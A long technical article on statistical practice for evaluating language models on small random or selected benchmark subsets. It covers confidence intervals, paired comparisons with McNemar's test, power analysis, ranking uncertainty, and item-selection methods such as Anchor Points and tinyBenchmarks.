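Multiplying out gives the quadratic equation 1.0384p² − 1.6384p + 0.64 = 0, whose solutions are 0.711 and 0.867, so the interval runs from 71.1% to 86.7%. It extends 8.9 points below 80% but only 6.7 points above, because there is less room above 80% than below. For a score of 50 out of 50, the same method gives 92.9% to 100%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, uses binomial probabilities directly instead of a bell curve. For 50 out of 50, its lower end is the accuracy at which a perfect score would have a 2.5% probability. Solving p⁵⁰ = 0.025 gives p = 92.9%, which matches Wilson's lower end. For 80 out of 100, the interval runs from 70.8% to 87.3%, slightly wider than Wilson's. It is the cautious choice because its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true accuracy, and usually higher.

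To compute a Bayesian interval, the researcher first describes her beliefs about the accuracy before the test with a prior distribution. With a uniform prior, every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. After 80 correct and 20 wrong answers, her updated belief follows a Beta(81, 21) distribution, and its middle 95% is almost identical to the Wilson interval. The Bayesian interval has a more natural interpretation, because she can say that the accuracy has a 95% probability of lying in this range, given her prior. All three intervals take a line or two of Python with the free library SciPy.

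### How small is too small for the simple formula?

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that researchers should give up the simple interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. On a real 20-question test of tool use, the simple interval extended above 100% for some models and had zero width for others. They then simulated evaluations with known true accuracies. They drew 100 accuracies from a uniform distribution and, for each one, generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). The simple 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and considerably less often with fewer. The bootstrap also fell short of 95%, but the Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to it at every size.

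The comparison somewhat favors the Bayesian interval. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees that its average coverage is 95%. They also simulated models that were mostly good or mostly bad, and report that the Bayesian interval generally did no worse than the simple one. The Wilson interval uses no prior and still did well in the main simulation, so the practical advice doesn't depend on the Bayesian interval's advantage.

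At 100 items, the difference between 92.5% and 95% coverage matters little for a model with a true accuracy of 80%, where the binomial probabilities give 93.3% for the simple interval and 94.1% for Wilson's. But at a true accuracy of 98%, the simple interval's coverage drops to about 87%, while Wilson's is about 95%. The simple formula is therefore least reliable for models that score close to 100% on a benchmark, as many of today's strongest models do. GPT-5.4, which scored 97% in Radau's MRI test, would be such a case on a subset of 100.

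Miller recommends the simple formula for evaluations with a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands, though they deliberately give no exact number at which it becomes safe. Neither sees much use for the bootstrap on a plain average. Their main disagreement is about grouped items. In simulations of small benchmarks with such items, Bowyer and colleagues found that even Miller's clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group reached the intended coverage. They again generated the data from the same model they used for the analysis, but Qiu's cluster bootstrap ran into the same difficulty on real results.

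Later work mostly supports the warning about small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also uses simulations and advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes another free library, which uses the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals for right-or-wrong scores and warns that both assume independent items. For a random subset of ungrouped items, a researcher can use the Wilson interval at every sample size. It costs nothing extra, and with thousands of items it gives nearly the same interval as the simple formula.

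### Missing answers and faulty judges

All these intervals measure only the uncertainty from drawing a random subset. They don't account for other errors in the score, and dropping failed calls can easily introduce one.

Suppose the model gets 90% of the 800 ordinary items right and 40% of the 200 hard items, again 80% overall. On half of the hard items it reasons for so long that the call times out. A typical random subset of 100 has 80 ordinary items with 72 correct answers, 10 hard items with 4 correct answers, and 10 hard items with no answer. If the researcher drops the timeouts, she reports 76 out of 90, or 84.4%, which is higher than 80% because all the dropped items are hard.

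A larger sample makes this worse. If she runs all 1,000 items, she gets 760 out of 900, which is still 84.4%, but the margin is now only about ±2.4 points, so the interval excludes the 80% that the model would have scored with more time. Replacing each failed item with a new random one doesn't help either, because the replacement will probably be easier than the item that failed.

The remedy depends on why the answer is missing. If the server returned an error unrelated to the item, she can resend the call, as long as her rule for resending doesn't depend on whether an answer was right. If her code couldn't read a reply, she should fix the code and rescore every reply, including those already marked correct. If the model refused, or ran out of the time or tokens she allowed, she should normally count the item as wrong and state the limit, because a user with the same limit would have got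 no answer either. In the example this gives 76%. She can also report the range from 76% to 86%, the score if every missing answer had been right. NAAIMES advises evaluators to read transcripts of failed runs, because an average can hide refusals, formatting errors and misread instructions.

Sometimes researchers can score only the outputs that work. *QuantEval* (Kang, Gong et al., 2026) asks models to program trading strategies, runs the programs on historical prices, and measures how far their returns differ from those of an expert's version. A program that crashes has no returns, so the average error covers only the programs that ran. A model whose programs crash on every difficult strategy could therefore look more accurate than one whose programs all run but are sometimes slightly wrong. Alongside the errors, the paper reports the share of programs that ran, and readers should look at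 that share first.

When a language model marks the answers, its mistakes are another source of error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) separates the error into parts and shows that the part caused by judges favoring particular systems can be reduced by adding judges but not by testing more items. Arawjo recommends having people mark a random portion of the answers and using the differences between their marks and the model's to correct both the score and its interval. The problem doesn't arise for a benchmark with a fixed answer key, such as the one about greatest common divisors.

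### What researchers report

Few papers give any interval. Arawjo cites an earlier survey of more than 400 published benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. Kang and colleagues, who are among the exceptions, warn that gaps of one to three points on their question sets may fall within the uncertainty. This is consistent with the margins at 80% accuracy, which are about ±3.1 points for their 660-question set and ±2.7 points for their 855-question set.

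Official guidance from NAAIMES now recommends that evaluators report standard errors or intervals with every result, and choose the number of items by weighing statistical precision against cost. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. In early 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, also asked for comments on a draft about benchmark testing, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

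Miller suggests that tables show the standard error in parentheses under the score, with separate columns for the number of questions and, if the questions are grouped, the number of groups. For a small subset, the interval is more informative than the standard error because it needn't be symmetric. The researcher could write: "80% (80 of 100 items, drawn at random without replacement from 1,000; 95% Wilson interval 71.1% to 86.7%; refusals and timeouts counted as wrong)."

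## Comparing models on the same small subset

The researcher now sends her 100 items to a second model, B, which gets 74 right, compared with 80 for the first model, A. She wants to report that A is better, but the 95% Wilson intervals overlap by more than ten points, running from 71.1% to 86.7% for A and from 64.6% to 81.6% for B.

Two models can really differ even when their intervals overlap, so treating overlap as a tie is too strict a rule. Many readers would still call the result above a tie for that reason, and some leaderboards use the same rule. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, counts how many neighboring models have intervals that don't overlap. It also treats every model above the lower end of the leader's interval as indistinguishable from the leader.

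### Why overlap is a poor test

Two intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores exceeds the sum of the two margins. By the simple formula, the margins are 7.8 points for A and 8.6 for B, so the gap would have to exceed 16.4 points. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, because one score would need a lot of good luck and the other a lot of bad luck at the same time. When the two scores are independent, their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is

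SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²) = √(0.040² + 0.044²) = 0.059.

The margin on the difference is 1.96 × 5.9 ≈ 11.6 points, so a gap of 13 points would be significant even though the intervals overlapped. Whenever two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant.

Even ±11.6 is wider than necessary, because it is calculated for two models that answered different items. A and B answered the same items, so a sample with many hard items would lower both scores but change the difference between them much less.

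*TraceDance* (2026), which builds agent benchmarks from records of real use, compares models on the same 107 benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 33.5% of the tests (interval 28.7% to 38.2%), and DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 29.3% (interval 24.8% to 34.0%). Each model's score lies inside the other's interval, but the interval for the difference between them is 1.7 to 6.6 points, which excludes zero.

### The paired interval

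To use the pairing, the researcher sorts her 100 items by what each model did with them.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 68 | 12 |
| A wrong | 6 | 14 |

For each item, she subtracts B's score from A's. The result is +1 on the 12 items that only A got right, −1 on the 6 that only B got right, and 0 on the other 82. The average is (12 − 6)/100 = 0.06, the same 6 points as before. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, or 0.18 − 0.06² = 0.1764. The standard error is √(0.1764/100) = 0.042, and the margin is 1.96 × 4.2 ≈ 8.2 points.

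The paired 95% interval is therefore 6 ± 8.2 points, from −2.2 to 14.2, compared with 6 ± 11.6 for the unpaired one. The narrower interval requires only keeping the item-by-item results. Miller calls it a "free" reduction in variance, since even unrelated models tend to get the same questions wrong.

Pairing often greatly reduces the number of items needed to detect a gap between two models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared every pair of five small open models on each of four benchmarks, for 40 comparisons in total. The unpaired method needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired method to detect the same gap.

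### McNemar's test

The paired interval uses a normal approximation, which may be inaccurate with only 18 discordant items (items that only one model got right). The exact version of McNemar's test (1947) avoids this approximation. It ignores the 82 items on which the models agree, because these cannot show which model is better. If A and B were equally good, each discordant item would be as likely to favor A as B.

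She therefore works out how often 18 fair tosses give 12 or more heads. This happens in 31,180 of the 262,144 possible sequences, or 11.9%. B could equally have come out ahead, so she doubles this to get a p-value of about 0.24, the probability of a split at least this uneven between equally good models. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, does this calculation with one SciPy function, which here would be `binomtest(12, 18, 0.5)`.

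With 18 discordant items, a split of 13 to 5 would still not be significant (p = 0.10), but 14 to 4 would be (p = 0.03). Model A would have needed a 10-point lead for the difference to be significant.

Many textbooks give an approximate version of the test, which compares (12 − 6)²/18 = 2 with a chi-squared distribution. Here it yields p = 0.16, well below the exact value. Chandrahas's library uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant items. The exact test is more conservative. In the typical case in Kotawala's simulations, it detected a real difference 76% of the time, compared with 79% for the approximate test. The two can also disagree on large benchmarks, so the researcher should choose her test before she sees the results. For one pair of models on 10,042 questions, Kotawala got p = 0.049 from the approximate test and p = 0.054 from the exact one.

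The paired interval includes both a 14-point lead for A and a small lead for B, so she can only report that 100 items were too few to tell which model is better. The p-value of 0.24 doesn't show that they are equally good.

### How many items a comparison needs

She could have known this in advance by calculating the study's power, which is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) brought power analysis to this field, where researchers had largely ignored it.

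The formula follows from two requirements. To be significant, the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of studies to clear that line, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. The true gap must therefore be 2.80 standard errors. If δ is the gap and d is the share of discordant items, the standard error is √((d − δ²)/n), and solving for n gives

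n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²)/δ².

With 18% discordant items and a gap of 3 points, the comparison needs 7.85 × (0.18 − 0.0009)/0.0009, or about 1,560 items. At 20 cents an item, that costs $312 per model.

She would need 1,560 items, more than the 1,000 in her benchmark, to compare the models' generalized accuracy, the underlying skill that the questions test. If she only wants to know which model would score higher on this benchmark, the finite population correction reduces the number to about 610.

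The more often two models agree, the fewer items she needs. The next table gives the number needed for 80% power without the correction. The last column approximates the case where two models near 80% accuracy get items right or wrong independently of each other.

| True gap | 10% discordant | 18% discordant | 34% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,840 | 14,120 | 26,680 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,560 | 2,960 |
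| 5 points | 310 | 560 | 1,060 |

Kotawala found that, among the top ten models on a public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, the number of questions needed to separate two models depended heavily on how correlated their right and wrong answers were. The second and third models were 1.73 points apart with a correlation of 0.93, so about 780 questions would be enough to separate them. The fifth and sixth models were slightly further apart, at 1.88 points, but their correlation was only 0.45, so separating them would take about 5,800.

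A very small test can still fail to distinguish models, even when they agree on most items. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for routing requests in twelve languages, has 322 test items, and pairs of its top five systems disagree on only 3.6% of them, or about 12 items. At a stricter significance level of 1%, the smallest gap it can reliably detect is 3.6 points, but the five systems lie within 2.8 points of each other.

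To use the formula, the researcher has to choose δ and estimate d. For δ she should take the smallest gap that would matter to her readers. Card and colleagues advise against using the observed gap to calculate a study's power after it is finished. For d she can use published item-by-item results from similar models, or her own results on other items of the same kind. On the reading test SQuAD 2.0, Card and colleagues found that two models' rate of agreement on the practice items predicted their rate on the test items almost perfectly. Her 20-item pilot is too small to estimate d, since it would contain only three or four discordant items.

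Several ordinary power calculators, including G\*Power, are built for two separate groups and return the number of items per group. Multiplying that number by one minus the correlation to allow for pairing gives about half the items the study needs. In Kotawala's example, with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 items, but the correct answer is 1,028.

A study with low power is also misleading when it finds a significant difference. If A's true lead were 3 points, a test on 100 items would have about an 11% chance of reaching significance. With 18 discordant items, the observed lead would have to be at least 10 points, more than three times the true lead. Card and colleagues warn that such studies exaggerate real effects and sometimes reverse their direction. They estimated that MRPC, a widely used test with 1,725 sentence pairs, could reliably detect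 improvements of about 1.6 points, but the papers that claimed a new record on it reported an average improvement of 0.6 points.

Finally, the formula assumes that she tests once, after collecting all the items. If she checks after every batch and stops as soon as the difference is significant, she will find too many false differences. Stricter thresholds can correct for this, but on MMLU-Pro they would have required about 2.15 times as many items.

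### Scores from different items

Many studies don't test all their models on the same items. They often run the open models on the full benchmark and the paid ones on a subset, as Zhang and colleagues did.

Suppose B is an open model that got 77% on all 1,000 items and 74 right out of the 100 that A answered. Comparing A's 80% with B's 77% is valid if the researcher drew A's items at random. B's full score has no sampling error, so the margin comes from A alone, and the gap in benchmark accuracy is 3 ± 7.4 points. She can also look up B's saved answers to the 100 items and make the paired comparison, which gives 6 ± 7.8 points with the finite population correction.

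She gets a better estimate by using all of B's results. B scored 3 points lower on the subset than on the full benchmark, so the subset was probably a little harder, which probably lowered A's score too. The regression estimator, a standard method from survey statistics, adds a fraction of those 3 points to A's score. The fraction is the covariance of the two models' item scores divided by the variance of B's, here 0.088/0.192 = 0.46. A's estimated full score becomes 80 + 0.46 × 3 = 81.4%, and its lead over B is 4.4 ± 6.4 points.

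None of this works if she took the first 100 items in the file. She could still compare A and B on those 100, but the result would describe only those items, and setting A's 80% against B's 77% would be meaningless.

*APEX-SWE* (2026) tested the same models on a private set of 200 software engineering tasks and a public set of 50. The models scored 12.8 points higher on average on the public set, and Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 40.5% to 58.7%. Comparing one model's public score with another's private score would therefore strongly favor the first. *APEX-SWE* attributes the difference to the small sample, but the 18-point rise for Opus is more than twice its standard error of about 8 points, so the public tasks may well be easier. Comparisons within each set were much more stable, with the same top two models and the same bottom three on both.

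Two papers may also draw different random subsets of the same benchmark. As Miller points out, a reader can still compare their scores with the unpaired formula if both papers used the same benchmark version, prompts and scoring. For A and B, the margin would be the ±11.6 points calculated above. Two random sets of 100 from 1,000 items share only about ten items, too few for a paired comparison. To make a paired comparison, one team has to run its model on the other team's items, which requires a published list of item identifiers and a model that is still available.

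Some researchers drop models that ran on fewer items than the others. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of questions about Indian financial regulation, tested twelve models on all 406 items and left out three that had run on only 120 to 150. This avoids comparing scores from different sets of items, but it discards answers that were already paid for. The other twelve models answered those items too, and the raw answers are public, so anyone can still make paired comparisons on the shared items. The results would apply to the whole benchmark only if the three models' items had been chosen at random.

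### Ranking more than two models

A table of eight models allows 28 pairwise comparisons. If all eight were equally good and the researcher tested each pair at the 5% level, she could expect one or two false differences. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so a difference is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. Holm's method, which is less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

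Using Bonferroni's threshold for 28 comparisons raises the number of items needed to detect a 3-point gap from 1,560 to about 3,130 when 18% of items are discordant. The researcher has to count every comparison she makes, including those she doesn't report. But if she states in advance that she will test only A against B, she needs no correction.

Chandrahas applied Holm's method to nine well-known models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. With a paired test, more of the gaps would probably have been significant.

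*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) turns such tests into an interval for each model's rank. If A is one of eight models, and two of the others are significantly better and three significantly worse, A's rank lies between 3 and 5. The intervals depend on what the researcher wants to generalize to. When Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 models on MMLU and treated each answer as a separate observation, almost every model had a definite rank. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the intervals widened and three models could each have been fourth.

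A bootstrap is easier to explain to readers. The researcher draws 100 items with replacement from her sample of 100, so some appear more than once and others not at all. She rescores every model on that draw and ranks them again. She repeats this thousands of times and reports how often each model kept its original rank. All the models must share each draw, or she loses the benefit of pairing.

The resulting percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. In the example, A would rank above B in about 92% of resamples, even though McNemar's test gives p = 0.24. The bootstrap percentage estimates how often A would stay ahead in new draws if the observed 6-point lead were the true one, not the probability that A is better.

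*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) used this method to check its own ranking of eight open models, all reached through one commercial endpoint. The models had to extract the rules and conditions from about 20 prompts. Each model received the same prompt more than once, and its score was the overlap between the elements it found each time, so the score measured consistency, not accuracy. The worst model kept its place in 99% of 10,000 resamples and the second worst in 86%, so the ranking could identify the least consistent model. It could not identify the most consistent one, because the top two models kept their places in only 68% of resamples each. The middle four kept theirs in 27% to 48%.

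Sarkar's panel is small and unbalanced, which limits what others can conclude from these percentages. The number of prompts per model ranged from 3 to 22, and the first-place model had only 3. Two MiniMax models scored 0.96 and 0.70, but both scored a perfect 1.00 on the only two prompts they shared. Sarkar also did not correct for the 28 comparisons. The measure is strict, since a model that drops one place counts as having lost its rank.

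The most stable rank in a table can be at the top or the bottom. Sarkar's worst model was far behind, scoring 0.39 against 0.58 for the next. In *TraceDance*, Claude Opus 4.8 was well ahead and ranked first in 99.9% of resamples, while the order of the four models below it changed between resamples.

First place on a crowded leaderboard may be weak evidence that an entry is the best. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) resampled the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified for 173 entries. The two leaders, tied at 79.2%, each stayed first in only about 30% of resamples, and the data could not determine the order within a top group of 13 entries.

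Xu and colleagues drew fewer than 500 tasks each time because the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable when models are nearly tied, as it treats a chance lead as real. Smaller draws are noisier, which makes a chance lead matter less but also makes small real leads harder to detect.

The winner's score is also likely to be too high, because a model usually comes first partly by luck. Xu and colleagues estimate this excess at 0.9 points for the SWE-bench leaders, more than the 0.8 points by which a new entry typically took the lead in 2025. The excess is larger on small subsets. If five models all had a true accuracy of 80% and each pair disagreed on 16% of the items, the highest score on 100 items would average about 83%. The researcher can avoid this bias by choosing the winner on one random subset and reporting its score on a fresh one.

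### When a small sample is enough

A few items are enough to detect a very large gap. In the exact McNemar test, six discordant items are enough if they all favor the same model, because six coin tosses have a 3% chance of coming up all heads or all tails. If one model gets 18 of 20 random items right and the other gets 8 of those 18 and no others, the discordant items split 10 to 0 and p is 0.002.

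Kang and colleagues tested models on programming 60 trading strategies. Nine of the ten open models produced no working programs, while the three proprietary models succeeded on 53% to 65% of the strategies. Sixty tasks are enough to establish that difference but too few to rank the proprietary models, whose largest gap was 39 working programs against 32, and Kang and colleagues avoid ranking them.

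A small sample can also be enough to tell whether a model clears a pass mark. Suppose a hospital will consider only models that answer at least 60% of a set of questions correctly, and a model gets 19 of 20 random ones right. The Wilson interval runs from 76.4% to 99.1%, well above the mark. If the hospital required 90%, the same 20 answers would not be enough to tell whether the model passes.

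## Choosing informative items instead of random ones

When the researcher compared A and B, the two models agreed on 82 of the 100 items. If she had known in advance which items they would disagree on, she could have spent the money on those.

Earlier models' answers can help an evaluator guess which items will be informative. If every model so far has got an item right, the next one probably will too. If earlier models nearly always got two items right or wrong together, she learns little more from running both than from running one. Since 2023, several methods have used such records to select a subset of items, also called a micro-benchmark, that should predict the full score or the ranking. The earlier models are called source models, and the new one is called the target model.

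### Anchor Points

In *Anchor Points*, Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) looked for a few items that could represent a whole benchmark. On classification tasks, they recorded each source model's confidence, the probability it gave to the correct answer.

They first convert each confidence c to its logit, log(c/(1 − c)). This stretches the 0–1 scale to the whole number line, which makes linear relationships between items easier to find. They then calculate how strongly the logits for each pair of items correlate across the source models. A high correlation means that models confident on one item tend to be confident on the other.

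A clustering algorithm called k-medoids picks the anchor points. Given a budget of, say, 10 items, it searches for the 10 that make the sum of

1 − correlation(item, its closest anchor)

over the whole benchmark as small as possible. Each remaining item joins the cluster of the anchor it correlates with most.

The target model answers only the anchors. Its score is its average confidence in the correct answers, with each anchor weighted by the size of its cluster. Suppose three anchors represent 500, 300 and 200 of 1,000 items, and the model's confidences are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69. This score is for ranking models and doesn't estimate their accuracy.

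Vivek and colleagues tested the method on six language tasks with 87 combinations of model and prompt. They used ten combinations as sources and ranked the other 77 with 1 to 30 items. The correlation with the full ranking (1 means the same order) averaged 0.61 for anchor points and 0.53 for random items. They warned that random items can do better in larger subsets. The method also needs probabilities that some paid API providers don't return.

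### tinyBenchmarks

Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, needed only right-or-wrong results. They borrowed item response theory (IRT), a set of statistical models behind exams such as the SAT. Its basic formula gives the probability that a model answers an item correctly:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−αθ + β)).

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the item's difficulty, and α measures how much the result depends on ability. If α = 2 and β = 1, a model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of answering correctly and a model with ability 0 has a 27% chance, so the item separates them well. If α = 0, both have the same chance and the item is useless for comparing them. Polo and colleagues allowed for up to 15 kinds of ability. With more than one kind, θ and α are lists of numbers, and αθ is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results.

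They estimated α and β for every item from the public results of about 300 source models, then clustered the items by these values and kept the item nearest the center of each cluster. As with Anchor Points, the target model answers only these items, and each is weighted by the size of its cluster. The weighted average is a first estimate of the full score.

The formula also gives a second estimate. With α and β fixed, we can estimate the target model's θ from its answers, then use the formula to predict its chance of getting each unanswered item right. Suppose it got 80 of 100 items right and the formula predicts an average of 76% on the other 900. The second estimate is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 76% = 76.4%.

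The final estimate is λ times the first plus (1 − λ) times the second. The first varies with the choice of items, while the second is steadier but may be biased if the formula fits badly. For n random items, Polo and colleagues set

λ = b²/(σ²/n + b²),

where b is the typical error of the formula's predictions and σ² is the variance of the item scores. With b = 0.03, σ² = 0.16 and n = 100, λ is 0.36 and the blended estimate is 77.7%. More items raise λ, so the direct result counts for more. For selected items they divide σ² by 4, on the assumption that the first estimate then varies half as much.

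On MMLU, 100 selected questions estimated the full score with an average error of about 2 points, and the error almost never exceeded 4. For a model with 60% accuracy, 100 random questions would give an average error of about 3.9 points, and about 380 would bring it down to 2. Selection therefore accounts for a roughly fourfold saving. The rest of the 140-fold saving that Polo and colleagues describe comes from accepting a small error instead of running the full test.

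### Flash-HELM

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, saved money by varying the number of items per model. Their procedure, Flash-HELM, first tests a new model on a few examples to estimate its rank. It uses many more only for models that rank near the top, where readers care most about the exact order. On the HELM benchmark, this cut computation by a factor of up to 200 with small changes in rank. They also checked the procedure on seven models they hadn't used to design it.

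HELM's ranking used 65,000 examples, so one two-hundredth of them is still about 325 examples. Perlitz and colleagues also found that removing whole datasets reduced the ranking's reliability much more than removing examples from each dataset did. Even with every example included, the ranking did not reliably show which model was best.

### Which models can a small subset separate?

A subset can reproduce a long ranking of models fairly well and still be useless for comparing two similar ones, because most pairs in the ranking are far apart in performance. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) therefore measures how reliability depends on the performance gap between two models.

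They used public results for up to 470 models on four benchmarks (MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BIG-bench Hard and GPQA). They compared four selection methods, including Anchor Points and the clustering step of tinyBenchmarks, against two kinds of random sampling, using subsets of 10 to 1,000 items (up to 200 on GPQA, which is small). In most experiments they built each subset using 300 source models, tested it on 50 others, and repeated this 50 times with new splits.

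The minimum detectable ability difference is the smallest gap between two models on the full benchmark at which the subset puts the better one first at least 80% of the time. It is calculated by checking whether the subset orders each pair of target models correctly, with the pairs grouped by their full-benchmark gap in steps of half a point.

With 10 items, no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA. Anchor Points did best at this size, and the other methods were often far worse. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 12.5 points and random sampling needed 20.

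Selecting informative items helps less as the subset grows. With 50 items from MMLU-Pro, the minimum gap between models that a method could separate was 6.6 points for random sampling, 5.2 for tinyBenchmarks and 4.1 for Anchor Points. With 100 items, it was 4.4 for random sampling and 3.7 for the other two methods. At about 250 items, random sampling was competitive on the three larger benchmarks, and every method could separate models about 2 points apart.

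At 1,000 items, Anchor Points was the worst method. Yauney and colleagues suspect the cause was its very uneven cluster sizes. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of the 1,000 clusters contained a single item, while the largest tenth contained half the benchmark, so a small share of the anchors determined much of the score.

Similar models are the hardest to rank. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to rank a pair correctly 80% of the time, but 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart. They conclude that a subset of this size is unlikely to preserve those comparisons. Many of these pairs would still be ranked correctly, since the success rate just below the threshold is almost 80%. Even with 1,000 items, 21% of the pairs were too close for most methods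 to rank this reliably.

The 80% standard is also lenient, because it requires only the correct order, not a significant difference. In the earlier example with 18% discordant items, two models that differ by 3 points would be ranked correctly 80% of the time with about 140 random items. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 1,560 items.

### When the new model is unlike the old ones

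Suppose one anchor stands for 40 items because each earlier model got them all right or all wrong. A new model, trained on different data, gets the anchor right but half of the other items wrong. Its estimated score on the 1,000 items is about 2 points too high, and its answers to the selected items would not reveal the error.

The confidence interval from a random subset holds for any model, however unusual, because it depends on how the researcher drew the items. In a selected subset, each item is either certain to be included or certain to be excluded, so there is no random draw from which to calculate an interval. The selection method's average error on past models can serve as a rough margin, but only for models that resemble them.

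Polo and colleagues expected larger errors for models that fail easy questions but answer hard ones correctly, and for models much stronger than the source models. They recommended updating the items regularly. In their own tests, the method still worked on the most recent models, and it lost only a little accuracy on 40 models specialized in fields such as biology or code.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, ran a harder test, comparing 11 methods on 19 benchmarks with 50 items per target model. In one setup, they split the models into sources and targets at random. In the other, they used the weaker half of the models as sources and the top 30% as targets. The table gives the average error in points for five of the methods.

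| Method | Targets similar to sources | Targets stronger than sources |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random items, regression on past models | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Anchor Points, weighted | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks, blended estimate | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW (predictions corrected with a random sample) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Careful item selection was unnecessary for models similar to those the regression learned from. A regression that predicts the full score from the answers to 50 random items beat both Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks. For stronger models, the same regression was very inaccurate because it had learned only from weak models. The tinyBenchmarks estimate was much more accurate than the regression for these models, but it no longer beat the plain average.

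Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also conclude that no method beats random sampling with twice as many items. Their average errors support this for stronger models (4.0 points for AIPW with 50 items, 3.1 for random sampling with 100) but not for similar models (2.9 for the regression with 50 items, 3.3 for random sampling with 100).

Most buyers of API access face something closer to the harder setup, because public item-by-item results come largely from open models. In the collection that Yauney and colleagues used, the best model scored 59% on MMLU-Pro and the largest had 141 billion parameters. Anyone who uses these results to predict a leading proprietary model's score is therefore extrapolating far beyond the models in the collection.

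Using answers from more earlier models may help a little. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) introduces a method that can use stored answers even when the earlier models answered different items, so partial runs of expensive models are also useful. But the accuracy of the predictions still depends on how closely the new model resembles the earlier ones, and Yauney and colleagues found that adding earlier models helped less than adding even a few items.

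### Using past results without losing the guarantee

The researcher can use past results to set each item's chance of being drawn, as long as every item has some chance and she records what it is. Suppose earlier models disagreed on 500 of her 1,000 items and nearly always got the other 500 right. She draws 80 of the disputed items, each with a 16% chance, and 20 of the easy ones, each with a 4% chance.

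She then weights each answer by one divided by its chance of selection, so a contested item counts as 6.25 items and an easy one as 25. These are called Horvitz–Thompson weights, after a 1952 survey statistics paper. They work because an item with a 4% chance of selection contributes 25 times its score in 4% of draws, so its average contribution equals its score. If the model gets 48 contested and all 20 easy items right, its estimated accuracy is (48 × 6.25 + 20 × 25)/1,000 = 80%. The plain average, 68%, would be far too low.

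If the new model's true accuracy is 60% on contested items and 98% on easy ones, this design has a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 4.1 for a simple random draw. If the model instead gets 60% of both groups right, the standard error is 6.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the random draw. In that case, her guess about the easy items has made the estimate less precise, but it is still unbiased.

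Weighted draws are most useful when the important items are rare. In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) built a money-laundering detection test from two sets of simulated bank transactions. One set has 1,015,669 transactions, of which only 1,251 are illicit, so a simple random draw of 1,000 would contain about one. They kept every illicit transaction, all 363 legitimate ones that conventional classifiers scored as most suspicious, and a random sample of the rest. This reduced the set 271-fold, to 3,753 transactions, and the other set was reduced 611-fold.

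The weights matter here because a model that calls every transaction illicit is right for a third of this subset but for only 0.12% of the full set. After weighting, seven open-weight language models did hardly better than this baseline.

Nitarach and colleagues tested the design on conventional classifiers with 500 repeated draws. They estimated F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of illicit transactions found. The typical error was 0 to 2.6 points, compared with 4.4 to 7.4 when they drew the legitimate transactions uniformly. The 95% intervals were still 27 to 55 points wide. An ordinary legitimate transaction in the sample stands for about 470 others on average, so one more false alarm can change the estimate greatly.

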